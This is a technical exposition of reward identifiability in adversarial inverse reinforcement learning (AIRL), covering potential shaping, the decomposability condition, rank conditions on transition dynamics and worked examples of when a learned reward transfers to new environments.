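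Their proof consists of the swap example, which shows that one action-dependent reward fails in one environment, whereas the theorem concerns every such reward. To prove the general case, suppose actions have no effect, so that every action from a given state leads to the same next state. Under a state-only true reward, all actions in a state then have the same Q-value, and the soft-optimal policy chooses each with equal probability. Under the learned reward r'(s,a), what follows is also the same for every action, so the Q-values of two actions a and b differ by r'(s,a) − r'(s,b). The policies agree only if that difference is zero, so r' cannot depend on the action.

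Using the same dynamics with each possible next state in turn shows that a reward r'(s,a,s') cannot depend on the action once s' is given, so we can write it as r'(s,s'). Let d(s,s') = r'(s,s') − r(s), and let F be the true value function minus the learned one. Gleave and Toyer show that if two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy under deterministic dynamics, then d(s,s') = γF(s') − F(s) on every possible transition. For any two states s and v, we can choose dynamics in which one action stays in s, another goes to v, and v is absorbing.

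- Staying in s gives d(s,s) = −(1 − γ)F(s), so d alone determines F(s). Staying in v determines F(v) in the same way.
- Moving from s to v gives d(s,v) = γF(v) − F(s).

Since s and v were arbitrary, d is potential shaping with F as the potential. This gives the corrected theorem. If γ is below 1, there are at least two actions, and the true reward r depends only on the state, then the rewards that are disentangled for all dynamics are exactly those of the form r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The only ones that don't depend on the next state are r(s) plus a constant. AIRL's f has the general form, and its reward term g is meant to be r(s) plus a constant.

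### Smaller sets of dynamics

The set of "all dynamics" includes a car whose steering wheel does nothing and a maze in which every step moves the agent to a random cell. A designer who moves a wall or disables two of a robot's legs needs the reward to work in only a few environments, and an action-dependent reward may be good enough for those. The error term above vanishes if every action leads to a state with the same potential as the state it led to before. If we add a fourth state C to the example, with Φ(C) = 1, and a leads to C instead of A, the learned reward is still correctly shaped.

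*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which the reward learned from a single expert transfers to small, local changes in the dynamics. Its condition for transfer to arbitrary dynamics requires at least two experts, observed under sufficiently different dynamics.

Some questions can be answered without a transferable reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that a reward-dependent quantity can be identified even if the reward can't, provided that every reward consistent with the observed choices gives the same answer. One example is how much more discounted reward the expert earns than a novice in the source environment, starting from the same state s₀. Shaping changes both totals by −Φ(s₀), so the difference stays the same.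 An analyst can therefore measure this difference without knowing Φ, but can't carry the figure over to new dynamics.

### Redistribution over next states

A reward that depends on the next state can be disentangled, but AIRL would have difficulty learning one because demonstrations constrain such rewards very little. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a soft-optimal policy determines a reward r(s,a,s') up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. An S'-redistribution is any change that preserves the expected reward of every state-action pair under the source dynamics.

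If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, raising the reward for landing in A by 10 and lowering the reward for landing in B by 10 is a redistribution. Any change to the reward of a transition that never happens is also a redistribution. In the three-state example, action a never leads from S to B before the swap, so a learned reward can assign +100 to that transition and still fit the expert perfectly. After the swap, the agent would pursue that transition. Better data from the source environment would not help. Skalse and colleagues show that even the full Q-function does not rule out these redistributions. An observer who sees trajectories from a given starting point, rather than the policy itself, also learns nothing about the rewards of transitions unreachable from there.

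Their Theorem 4.2 shows how bad this can be for transfer. For any true reward, any source and target dynamics, and any function L(s,a), some redistribution of the true reward under the source dynamics has expected value L(s,a) in the target environment, for every state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed. The proof uses two equations for each such pair, one fixing the average reward under the old probabilities and one fixing it under the new ones. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent.

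For example, suppose that an action leads to A or B with probability 0.5 each in the source and with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 in the target, and that its true reward is zero. A learned reward of −500 for landing in A and +500 for landing in B averages zero in the source but −100 in the target. The theorem does not bound the learned reward, but when the probabilities change only slightly, a large error requires a very large reward. If the learned reward had to stay between −1 and 1 and still average zero in the source, its average in the target could be at most 0.2 away from zero.

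Redistribution is impossible once the reward no longer depends on the next state, because each state-action pair then has a single reward value. Skalse and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment, a reward r(s,a) can still include any shaping term, since the state and action determine the next state. A state-only reward rules out most shaping terms. It can always include a constant, and whether it can include any others depends on how the source environment's states are connected, which is what the decomposability condition concerns.

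| The learned reward reads | Changes to the true reward that still fit the expert in the source | Rewards disentangled for all dynamics, if the true reward is state-only |
|---|---|---|
| state, action, next state | shaping and redistribution | r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| state, action | shaping, averaged over the source dynamics | r(s) + constant |
| state | shaping whose average is the same for every action | r(s) + constant |

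### Goals that depend on more than the state

The argument for a state-only g assumes that the expert's goal also depends only on the state. Reaching a spot in a maze is such a goal, and so is running forwards if the state includes velocity.

Rewards that account for effort usually depend on the action as well as the state. If a robot's designers penalize the force its motors apply, actions that use different amounts of force in the same state have different rewards. The argument about ineffective actions then rules out a state-only reward. When actions have no effect on the future, only the reward can make the expert prefer one to another, so a disentangled reward has to reproduce the true difference r(s,a) − r(s,b) exactly. A state-only reward makes that difference zero, so it cannot be disentangled for all dynamics, however it is trained.

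Prices raise the same problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) uses economist John Rust's study of bus maintenance, in which a manager decides when to replace an engine. The cost of a new engine belongs to the action "replace". A state-only reward could imitate this cost with a penalty on the state "zero miles on the engine", as long as replacement is the only way into that state and the bus always drives afterwards. The penalty would apply twice if the bus stood idle for a month after a replacement, and never if the garage started fitting used engines. Rawat and Rust write that economic applications rarely satisfy the state-only assumption, because people's payoffs inherently depend on their choices.

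Sometimes the designer can repair this by enlarging the state. If the state includes a robot's battery level, a state-only reward can penalize some of the robot's effort, and it still works when a headwind makes every movement use more energy. A driver's dislike of hard braking becomes state-only if the state includes the car's acceleration. In general, the designer can store the last action in the state and penalize it one step later, dividing the penalty by γ to make up for the delay. The guarantee then covers only environments that record the action correctly. Skalse and colleagues also warn that the observer may have no data on such auxiliary states.

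Fu and colleagues' imitation tests suggest that restricting the reward to the state can hurt imitation. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored about 1,840 with an action-dependent reward, close to the expert's 1,811, but only 892 with a state-only one. On Swimmer the two versions scored almost the same, 139 and 136. A true reward that penalizes effort could produce a gap like the one on Half-Cheetah, though the tests did not isolate the cause.

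## The decomposability condition and the recovery theorem

Even when the expert's reward depends on the state alone, an observer who considers only state-only rewards can infer a wrong one. In the three-state example, S leads to A or B, both of these lead back to S, and the true reward is 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B. A reward of 1 in S, 0.1 in A and −1.9 in B produces the same expert behavior. The reward in A is still 2 higher than in B, so the log-odds of choosing a over b are still 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the expert has no other choice to make.

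Now suppose that in the target environment the agent can also stay where it is.

| | True reward | False reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in S, A, B | 0, 1, −1 | 1, 0.1, −1.9 |
| Log-odds of a against b in the source | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Value of staying in S forever | 0 | 10 |
| Value of staying in A forever | 10 | 1 |

These values leave out the entropy bonus. An agent that starts in S and maximises the false reward stays there and earns no true reward, although going to A and staying there would be worth 9.

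Fu and colleagues exclude such cases with the decomposability condition, a requirement on how the states of the source environment connect. When transitions are deterministic, the condition is sufficient, and Cao and colleagues proved it is also necessary.

### What the expert's choices compare

With deterministic transitions, each action a in state s leads to a single state, written s_a. If the reward depends only on the state, then Q(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s_a). The term r(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out of the expert's log-odds:

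log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ[V(s_a) − V(s_b)].

From the expert's choices, the observer can therefore only compare the values of states that the expert can reach in one step from the same state. In the three-state example, the choice in S shows that V(A) exceeds V(B) by 2. The observer can't compare V(S) with V(A), because there is no state from which the expert can choose between S and A. The discount factor must also be above zero, a premise that Gleave and Toyer state explicitly. An expert with γ = 0 ignores where its actions lead, so under a state-only reward it chooses all actions equally often and the observer learns nothing about the reward.

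The log-odds formula also lets the observer test whether a state-only reward can explain the expert. If it can, two actions that lead to the same state must have equal probability, and if the observer can compare two states by more than one route, the routes must give the same difference in value. The *Identification Boundary* page of the econirl library's documentation suggests the rougher test of fitting a state-only reward and checking how well the resulting policy matches the expert. The true reward almost certainly depends on the action if, after 200 rounds, the discriminator's loss has levelled off above log 2 and the two policies still differ by more than 0.10 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions).

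Suppose now that two state-only rewards, r and r', both explain the expert. Like any two rewards that do so, they differ only by potential shaping. If u = V' − V is the difference between their soft value functions, then for every possible step from s to s',

r'(s) − r(s) = u(s) − γu(s').

The left side is the same whichever successor s' the agent moves to, so u must have the same value at every successor of a given state.

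The converse also holds. If a function u has a single value across the successors of each state, then the r' defined by the last equation depends only on the state. By Cao and colleagues' formula for candidate rewards, with v = V + u, r' has the same policy as r. The false reward in the table comes from setting u to 1 in S and 0 in A and B. This adds 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 to the reward in S, and 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9 to the rewards in A and B.

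### Linked states and Lemma B.1

Two states are *directly linked* if some state, possibly one of the two, can reach both in one step. If x is linked to y and y is linked to z, then x and z are also linked. An environment satisfies the *decomposability condition* if all its states are linked with one another.

Fu and colleagues do not specify how actions enter this definition, and Cao and colleagues object that the theorem is false on some readings. For example, if the expert has only one action and it leads to a random state, all states may be linked, but the expert never makes a choice to learn from. This problem does not arise with deterministic transitions, because reaching two different states from the same state always takes two different actions.

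The decomposability condition gets its name because it lets Lemma B.1 split an equation that mixes functions of the current state with functions of the next state into two separate statements. A compact version uses two functions, p and q.

*Lemma.* Suppose all states are linked, and p(s) = q(s') for every possible step from s to s'. Then p and q equal the same constant at every state.

*Proof.* Let x and y be directly linked, so that some state s can reach both. Then q(x) = p(s) = q(y), so q has the same value at both ends of any chain of links. Since all states are linked, q equals one constant k everywhere. Every state s has at least one successor s', so p(s) = q(s') = k as well.

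Fu and colleagues write the lemma with four functions, assuming a(s) + b(s') = c(s) + d(s'). This matches the version above with p = a − c and q = d − b. They state the equation for all pairs s and s'. That would make the condition on links unnecessary, because holding s' fixed shows that p is constant. But in the theorems the equation holds only for steps the environment allows, and Gleave and Toyer correct the lemma by restricting it to those steps.

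### Theorem 5.1

*Theorem.* Let the true reward be r(s), let the source environment have deterministic transitions, and let all its states be linked. If a state-only reward r'(s) gives the expert's policy in that environment, then r' is disentangled for all dynamics.

*Proof.* The difference equation can be written as u(s) − r'(s) + r(s) = γu(s'). The left side depends on the current state and the right side on the next one, so by the lemma, γu is constant. Hence u equals some number C everywhere, and

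r'(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)C.

With an infinite horizon, adding a constant to every reward does not change the soft-optimal policy, so r' and r give the same policy under all dynamics.

This result makes transfer possible. An observer who watches the expert in one suitable environment can predict what an agent with the same goal would do in any other environment with the same states and actions. Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for random transitions, but their proof for that case has a gap.

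### Why the condition is necessary

Cao and colleagues show that if the condition fails in a deterministic environment, some state-only reward explains the expert but is wrong. The construction of such a reward starts by grouping linked states together and keeping unlinked states apart. A state that nothing leads to forms its own group. The successors of any one state are directly linked, so they are all in the same group.

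If there are two or more groups, we can set u to 1 on one group and 0 on the rest. The successors of any given state then all have the same value of u, so r'(s) = r(s) + u(s) − γu(s') is a state-only reward that yields the expert's policy.

r' is not just r plus a constant. If it were, with constant k, then u(s) = k + γu(s') for every step. At the state where u is largest, this gives u_max ≤ k + γu_max, so u_max ≤ k/(1 − γ). At the state where u is smallest, the same argument gives u_min ≥ k/(1 − γ). So u would have to be constant, but it takes the values 0 and 1.

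The state-only assumption therefore leaves the observer with one undetermined number per group instead of one per state. One of these numbers is the harmless constant. The three-state example has two groups, S by itself and A with B, so one harmful number remains.

Cao and colleagues also state that the condition fails exactly when there are two sets of states, X and Y, such that the agent will be in Y at the next step if and only if it is in X now, with Y neither empty nor the whole state space. Adding c to the reward of every state in X and subtracting c/γ from that of every state in Y then has no effect on behaviour, because each gain of c is followed one step later by a loss of c/γ, which discounting reduces to c. (A state in both sets gets both changes.) The false reward in the table has this form, with A and B in X, S in Y, and c = −0.9.

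A false reward of this kind still gives the right policy in a new environment if each state's new successors come from the same group as its old ones, because u(s') then has the same value as before. For example, if actions a and b swap destinations, S still leads only to A and B, and an agent trained on the false reward correctly switches to b. Letting the agent stay in S exposes the error because S can then lead to itself, which is outside the group of A and B.

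### Theorem C.1

Theorem 5.1 concerns any state-only reward that explains the expert, whatever method produced it. Theorem C.1 applies the same reasoning to AIRL's two learned functions, the reward term g and the shaping term h.

*Theorem.* Suppose that the source environment has deterministic transitions, all its states are linked, and the true reward is state-only. If AIRL reaches its optimum with f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), then g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the true soft value function plus a constant.

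*Proof.* At the optimum, f equals log π(a|s) on every possible step. Rearranging gives

g(s) = log π(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s).

This is Cao and colleagues' formula with v = h, so g is a reward that explains the expert's behavior, and h is the soft value function for g. By Theorem 5.1, g = r + c for some constant c.

The same step shows how the two constants are tied. Adding c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the value of every state. Therefore

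h(s) = V(s) + c/(1 − γ).

Kang derives the relation between the two constants, which Fu and colleagues leave unspecified. With γ = 0.9, a shift of 1 in g comes with a shift of 10 in h, and with γ = 0.99, the shift in h is 100.

Kang stresses that AIRL's optimum contains no information about the expert beyond the action probabilities, which economists have long estimated directly from choice data. The state-only assumption and the links between states are therefore what make it possible to recover the reward, and the adversarial training only estimates log π. In a small environment, an analyst could count the expert's choices and solve the same equations without training a discriminator.

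The theorem also assumes that AIRL has reached its optimum exactly, which training does not guarantee.

### A worked recovery

Adding a "stay" action in S repairs the three-state example. S now leads to itself as well as to A and B, so all three states are linked. The expert's soft value in S solves

V(S) = log[exp(0.9 V(S)) + exp(0.9 V(A)) + exp(0.9 V(B))],

where V(A) = 1 + 0.9 V(S) and V(B) = −1 + 0.9 V(S). The solution is V(S) ≈ 8.483, which gives V(A) ≈ 8.635 and V(B) ≈ 6.635. In S, the expert stays with probability 0.428, goes to A with probability 0.491 and goes to B with probability 0.081.

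An observer who knows only these probabilities and where each action leads can write one equation for each possible step. Its right-hand side is the logarithm of that step's probability, which is zero for the forced moves back to S.

| Step | Equation |
|---|---|
| stay in S | g(S) + 0.9 h(S) − h(S) = −0.8483 |
| S to A | g(S) + 0.9 h(A) − h(S) = −0.7118 |
| S to B | g(S) + 0.9 h(B) − h(S) = −2.5118 |
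| A to S | g(A) + 0.9 h(S) − h(A) = 0 |
| B to S | g(B) + 0.9 h(S) − h(B) = 0 |

There are five equations and six unknowns, which leaves one number free. Setting h(S) = 0 uses it up, and the rest follows:

- The first equation gives g(S) = −0.848.
- The second gives h(A) = (−0.7118 + 0.8483)/0.9 ≈ 0.152, and the third gives h(B) = (−2.5118 + 0.8483)/0.9 ≈ −1.848.
- The last two give g(A) = h(A) ≈ 0.152 and g(B) = h(B) ≈ −1.848.

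The recovered reward is (−0.848, 0.152, −1.848), which is the true reward (0, 1, −1) minus 0.848. The constants are related as the theorem requires, with h(S) = V(S) − 0.848/0.1 = 0.

In the target environment where the agent can stay anywhere, staying in A forever is now worth 1.52 and staying in S forever is worth −8.48. The gap is 10, as under the true reward. But the constant matters if an episode can end early and everything after the end counts as zero, because each step in S now gives a reward of −0.848 and the agent would gain by ending the episode there.

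Removing the "stay" action removes the first equation. Then g(S) can be any number, even with h(S) set to zero, as long as g(A) and g(B) change to match. The difference g(A) − g(B) is still 2, so the observer ranks A and B correctly but cannot compare either with S.

If the "stay" action remained but g could depend on the action, the five equations would have eight unknowns, again leaving one free number per state.

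### Long chains and rare actions

The theorems treat links as either present or absent, but when the observer has only an estimate of the expert's policy, the number of links between two states also matters. Suppose each value of f is wrong by at most ε. Comparing two actions in the same state then gives the difference in value between their destinations with an error of at most 2ε/γ. Over a chain of L links, the errors can add up to 2Lε/γ. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the estimated difference in value between two states 50 links apart could be off by about 1.1, which is larger than the gap between S and A in the example. This is a worst case, since errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

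Links through rare actions are another weak point. If the expert takes a linking action once in a thousand visits, 10,000 visits give only about ten examples, so the logarithm of its probability is uncertain by about 0.3. Cao and colleagues make this point more generally. Their results depend on solving systems of linear equations, and if a system is close to having more than one solution, small errors in the policy or the dynamics can cause large errors in the reward.

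### Environments that fail

Gleave and Toyer give the smallest example of a failure, an environment with two states where each leads only to the other. Neither state can reach both in one step, so the two are not linked.

Their second example is a grid in which the agent must move up, down, left or right at every step. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour. All white cells are linked with one another, and so are all black cells, but no white cell is linked with a black one. With γ = 0.9, an observer could add 0.9 to the reward of every white cell and subtract 1 from that of every black cell without changing the expert's behaviour. Suppose the true reward is 1 in a single black goal cell and 0 elsewhere. The altered reward is then 0 at the goal and 0.9 on every white cell. An agent that could stay in place would prefer staying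 on any white cell, for a discounted return of 9, to staying at the goal, for a return of 0.

The grid satisfies the condition if an action can leave the agent in its cell. Many grid programs allow this without a separate "stay" action, because the agent stays where it is when it walks into a wall. One such wall is enough to link the two colours, so whether a maze satisfies the condition can depend on how the programmer handled collisions.

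The chessboard is periodic, meaning that the agent passes through sets of states in a fixed order and returns to the first after a fixed number of steps. Cao and colleagues show that every periodic environment has the same defect, because adding c to the rewards in one set and subtracting c/γ from those in the next leaves behaviour unchanged. Layered environments, where each stage leads only to the next, fail for the same reason even if the agent never returns to the start. Any environment whose state includes a clock is layered, since a state at time 5 leads only to states at time 6.

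Breaking the period does not always satisfy the condition. Suppose there are three rooms, P, Q and R. From P the agent may stay or go to Q, from Q it must go to R, and from R it must return to P. The agent can stay in P for any number of steps, so there is no fixed period. But R is the only successor of Q, and no other room leads to R, so R is linked to neither P nor Q. An agent in Q always collects the reward of R one step later, so its behaviour depends only on r(Q) + γr(R). With γ = 0.9, raising the reward in R by 1 and lowering that in Q by 0.9 cannot be detected from the agent's behaviour. According to Kang, deterministic systems with little branching routinely fail the condition because of corridors like this one.

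Fu and colleagues suggest adding a "stay" action to every state of an environment in which every state can reach every other. This always satisfies the decomposability condition, because each state becomes linked with its own successors, which makes any path between two states a chain of links.

States that no transition leads to are another source of failure. If a task starts in a state that the agent leaves at once and can never revisit, the reward in that state affects no decision, so the observer can learn nothing about it. This is harmless until a target environment lets the agent return to that state, because the learned reward there is arbitrary or whatever value the neural network extrapolated from similar states.

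Missing data can cause the opposite problem when the recorded agent enters a state but never leaves it. Suppose that the true reward is 1 at a goal and 0 everywhere else, and that each recording stops when the expert arrives. g(goal) appears only in the equations for steps that begin at the goal, and the recordings contain no such steps. The data still reflect the value of reaching the goal, but only through h(goal). If the other premises hold, g is constant on all the other states and undetermined at the goal, so the designer loses the useful information by discarding h. Continuing the recordings while the agent remains at the goal supplies the missing equation.

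### Do standard benchmarks satisfy it?

For a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a computer can check the condition quickly. For each state, it merges all the successors into one group, and after the last state it tests whether a single group contains every state. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a related finite-horizon problem with deterministic transitions, along with efficient algorithms for testing them.

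Nobody has published such a check for the MuJoCo simulated robots and Atari games on which researchers usually test AIRL, and Gleave and Toyer report that they could not determine whether these satisfy the condition. Fu and colleagues state without proof that all the environments in their experiments satisfy it. The three-state layout in their appendix, which they use for a different purpose, does not. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes replacing the condition with a matrix rank test, which it describes as easier to satisfy in practice.

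A simple example gives some reason to doubt that the robots satisfy the condition. Suppose an agent pushes a point that moves along a line with position x and velocity v. In each time step of length Δt, a basic simulator moves the point to x + vΔt and then changes its velocity according to the push. The push doesn't affect the next position, so all successors of a state have the same position. Two states can therefore be linked only if their positions are equal, and the condition fails. It also fails if the simulator updates the velocity first, because all successors of a state then have the same value of x − vΔt.

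This ambiguity affects a common kind of task. If u is the position x, a reward of γvΔt for moving forwards fast leads to the same behaviour as a reward of (1 − γ)x for being far forwards. An observer of a runner in this simulator could not tell whether it was being rewarded for speed or distance.

The confusion would not matter in many transfer tests. If the designer weakens the motor or makes the point heavier, the position still advances by vΔt, each state's successors stay in the same group, and either reward gives the right policy. The two rewards would lead to different behaviour on a track where a conveyor belt covers one stretch, because only the agent rewarded for distance would gain from being carried. Robot simulators model many joints and usually take several small time steps for each action, so this calculation does not show whether they satisfy the condition.

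## Random transitions and the exact condition for recovery

The gap in Fu and colleagues' proof for random transitions matters because, when an action can lead to several states, part of the reward can be impossible to recover even if the environment satisfies the decomposability condition. Separately, random transitions can leave AIRL's discriminator with no exact optimum.

### Where the proof breaks

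Suppose again that two state-only rewards, r and r', both explain the expert, and let u = V' − V be the difference between their soft value functions. With random transitions, the equation that relates them contains an average over next states:

r'(s) − r(s) = u(s) − γE[u(s') | s, a] for every action a.

The left side of this equation does not depend on the action, so the *average* of u over next states must be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues derive the equation and draw a stronger conclusion, that u must have the same value at every successor of s. This follows if each action has only one possible outcome, because the average is then the value at that outcome. Gleave and Toyer allow random transitions in their version of the proof until they reach this equation, and only then assume deterministic ones, to show where the assumption is needed.

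Recovery can fail, for example, in an environment with three states and two actions where the probabilities of the next state do not depend on the current state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of moving there after a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of moving there after b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| True reward | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| False reward | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Any state can reach all three in one step, so all the states are linked. Specifying which actions link them would not help, since both actions can lead to every state.

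Because the agent's position does not affect what happens next, V(s) is r(s) plus a number that is the same for all states. With γ = 0.9, the log-odds of a against b are therefore

0.9 × [0.2 V(1) − 0.2 V(2)] = 0.18 × [r(1) − r(2)] = 1.8,

and the expert takes a with probability 0.858 in every state. V(3) has dropped out. Both actions lead to state 3 with probability 0.2, so a bonus there gives the expert no reason to prefer either one. The false reward, with its bonus of 20, produces exactly the same behaviour as the true one. In this case u is 36 in states 1 and 2 and 56 in state 3, so linked states have different values of u, but the average of u is 40 after either action.

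Now suppose the dynamics change so that a always leads to state 1 and b always leads to state 3. An agent trained on the true reward has log-odds of 0.9 × 10 = 9 in favour of a and collects almost 10 per step. An agent trained on the false reward has log-odds of 9 in favour of b, so it spends nearly all its time in state 3 and collects almost no true reward.

Kim and colleagues, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more extreme case, in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. They add 10 to the reward of a single state. The soft-optimal expert still chooses every action with equal probability, because its actions don't affect which state comes next.

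### The rank condition

The corrected equation leads to an exact condition for recovery. The condition uses the *action-difference matrix* D, which is defined relative to a chosen reference action a0. D has one row for each state s and each action a other than a0. That row is T(·|s,a) − T(·|s,a0), the change in next-state probabilities when the agent takes a instead of a0.

*Theorem.* Suppose 0 < γ < 1 and the true reward is state-only. Among state-only rewards, the expert's policy identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if D has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

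*Proof.* If r and r' both explain the expert, then γE[u(s')|s,a] is the same for every action in s. Subtracting the equation for a0 from the equation for a gives γDu = 0, so Du = 0 because γ is not zero. Conversely, any u with Du = 0 defines a state-only reward r'(s) = r(s) + u(s) − γE[u(s')|s,a0]. By Cao and colleagues' formula for candidate rewards, r' has the expert's policy.

Each row of D sums to zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Every constant function u therefore satisfies Du = 0, and the rank of D cannot exceed |S| − 1. If the rank is |S| − 1, the constants are the only solutions, so r' = r + (1 − γ)C for some constant C. If the rank is lower, some non-constant u is also a solution, and the resulting r' is not r plus a constant. This follows from the same argument about the largest and smallest values of u as in the deterministic case, which still works because an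 average never lies outside the range of the values averaged.

In general, the policy leaves |S| − rank(D) numbers undetermined, including the harmless constant. In the noisy example, every row of D is (−0.2, 0.2, 0) when a is the reference action. D therefore has rank 1, and the two undetermined numbers are the constant and the bonus on state 3.

Cao and colleagues prove the same result in different terms. For each action, they take the set of functions u that the corresponding block of D sends to zero, and they require that only constant functions belong to all these sets. By the rank–nullity theorem, this is equivalent to D having rank |S| − 1. They state the result for discount factors from 0 upwards, but it fails at 0 because the expert's choices then don't depend on a state-only reward.

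A third action, c, can make recovery possible in the noisy example if it leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The row for c is then (−0.2, 0, 0.2), which brings the rank of the matrix to 2. Under the true reward, the expert takes a with probability 0.75, and b and c with probability 0.12 each. Under the false reward, it would take c with probability 0.84. The matrix combines the rows of all states, so c could have these transition probabilities in just one state and duplicate a in all the others.

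### Does any state-only reward fit?

The rank condition says that at most one state-only reward explains the expert, apart from a constant. Whether there is one at all is a separate matter, which Cao and colleagues settle in their Theorem 5. A state-only reward exists if and only if some function v of the state satisfies

log π(a|s) − log π(a0|s) = γ Σ D(s,a; s') v(s') for every s and a,

where the sum runs over next states and D(s,a; s') is the entry of D in the row for s and a and the column for s'. With k actions there are |S|(k − 1) equations but only |S| unknowns, so most policies fail this test when there are more than two actions. Policies can fail it with two actions as well. In the original noisy example, the right side is the same in all three states, so an expert who takes a more often in state 1 than in state 2 cannot have a state-only reward.

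The equations also give a way to compute the reward without adversarial training. If the policy and the dynamics are known, one can solve the equations for v and then set r(s) = log π(a0|s) − γE[v(s')|s,a0] + v(s). If there is no exact solution but D has full rank, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution. The resulting reward still explains the expert's behavior, and in one sense it depends on the action as little as possible.

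### Linked states as a special case

With deterministic transitions, each row of D is either zero or contains a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere. The two non-zero entries correspond to two states that the agent can reach from the same state, and Du = 0 means that u is equal at both. If we link every such pair, u must be constant within each connected group of states but can differ between groups. The rank of D is therefore |S| minus the number of groups, and it equals |S| − 1 exactly when all states belong to one group, which is the decomposability condition.

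| Environment | States | Rank of D | Free numbers besides the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, A and B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| S, A and B, with "stay" in S | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Chessboard grid without "stay" | n | n − 2 | 1 |
| Noisy example | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy example with action c | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Every next state equally likely | n | 0 | n − 1 |

When transitions are random, linking is still necessary but no longer sufficient. It is necessary because all possible successors of a state lie in the same group, so a function u that is constant on each group has the same average after every action from that state. It is not sufficient because a link between two states means only that both can follow the same state, and the agent may be unable to shift probability from one to the other.

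Cao and colleagues give a case in which linking is sufficient despite the randomness. Each state must have as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. A weighted combination of actions, with some weights negative, then has the same effect in the equations as moving to a chosen state for certain. The noisy example has two actions for three possible next states, and action c supplies the third. A state with ten possible next states needs at least ten actions. The rank condition can hold with fewer, because it combines information from the expert's choices in different states.

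### Variables beyond the agent's control

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) write the condition in the same rank form in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They derive it for two experts who share a reward and an environment but discount the future differently, and they note that it matches Cao and colleagues' condition for one expert and a state-only reward.

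They also prove a negative result about *exogenous* variables, parts of the state whose changes depend only on their own previous value. Weather, customer demand and stock prices are often modelled this way. If the state contains such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify a general reward up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment.

The same obstacle arises with state-only rewards and a single expert. If u is any function of the exogenous variable alone, its average over next states is the same for every action, so Du = 0 and the rank condition fails. For example, suppose a delivery robot's state records whether rain is falling on it, and the source environment is a city without shelter. The robot may be heavily penalised for getting wet, but we cannot infer this from its behaviour, because it gets equally wet whatever it does.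 Missing the penalty does no harm in another city without shelter, but in a city with covered streets, the learned reward gives the robot no reason to use them unless it happens to include the penalty by chance.

State 3 in the noisy example works the same way. The agent is there at the next step with probability 0.2, regardless of its current position or action.

### Estimated transition probabilities

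Checking the rank requires the transition probabilities, which an observer usually has to estimate. Rolland and colleagues warn that very small estimation errors can change the matrix's rank, and they derive a separate condition for estimated transitions.

In the noisy example, suppose the observer estimates every probability correctly except those for action b in state 2, which come out as 0.30, 0.49 and 0.21 instead of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Errors of this size are normal after 1,000 tries of the action. The rows of D for states 1 and 2 now differ slightly, so the estimated matrix has rank 2 and seems to identify the reward. But the estimate of V(3) depends entirely on the spurious difference of 0.01, so the observer would get a definite answer for state 3 that is just noise. If the observer's estimate of the log-odds in state 2 is also off by 0.03, the estimated gap between V(2) and V(3)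 changes by 0.03/(0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3.

It is safer to check the singular values of D, which measure how much D scales different patterns of u. One is always zero because Du = 0 when u is constant. If the next smallest is no larger than the estimation error, the data do not support a conclusion about the corresponding pattern of rewards.

### Narrower classes of reward

The rank condition applies when the reward can be any function of the state. If the observer can rule out some of these functions, a weaker condition on the environment is enough. In the noisy example, suppose the observer knows that state 1 is the only goal and that states 2 and 3 have a reward of zero. Only the size of the goal's reward is then unknown, and dividing the log-odds by 0.18 gives its value, 10, even though D has rank 1.

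*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) generalises this to any class of rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. When the expert has no safety constraints, the condition is that zero is the only reward in the class that is also a shaping term averaged over the source dynamics. The expert's policy then determines the reward exactly, with no free constant. State-only rewards meet this condition if D has rank |S| − 1 and the observer fixes the reward of one state at zero, which removes nonzero constant rewards from the class.

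In Fu and colleagues' robot experiments, the reward term g was a weighted sum of the numbers describing the state. Such a g may be identifiable in an environment where an arbitrary function of the state is not. This restriction helps only if the true reward is also a weighted sum of those numbers.

### Experts who know when the task ends

The theorems so far assume an infinite horizon and an expert whose policy never changes. An expert with a deadline changes its policy as the deadline approaches, and those changes give extra information about the reward.

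Kim and colleagues study deterministic environments with a finite horizon and a reward that may depend on the action but not on the time. They call a reward *weakly identifiable* if the observer can learn the difference in total reward between any two trajectories with the same starting state, and *strongly identifiable* if the observer can learn the reward of every state-action pair up to one overall constant. Weak identifiability always holds when transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, because the expert follows each possible trajectory with probability proportional to exp(total reward).

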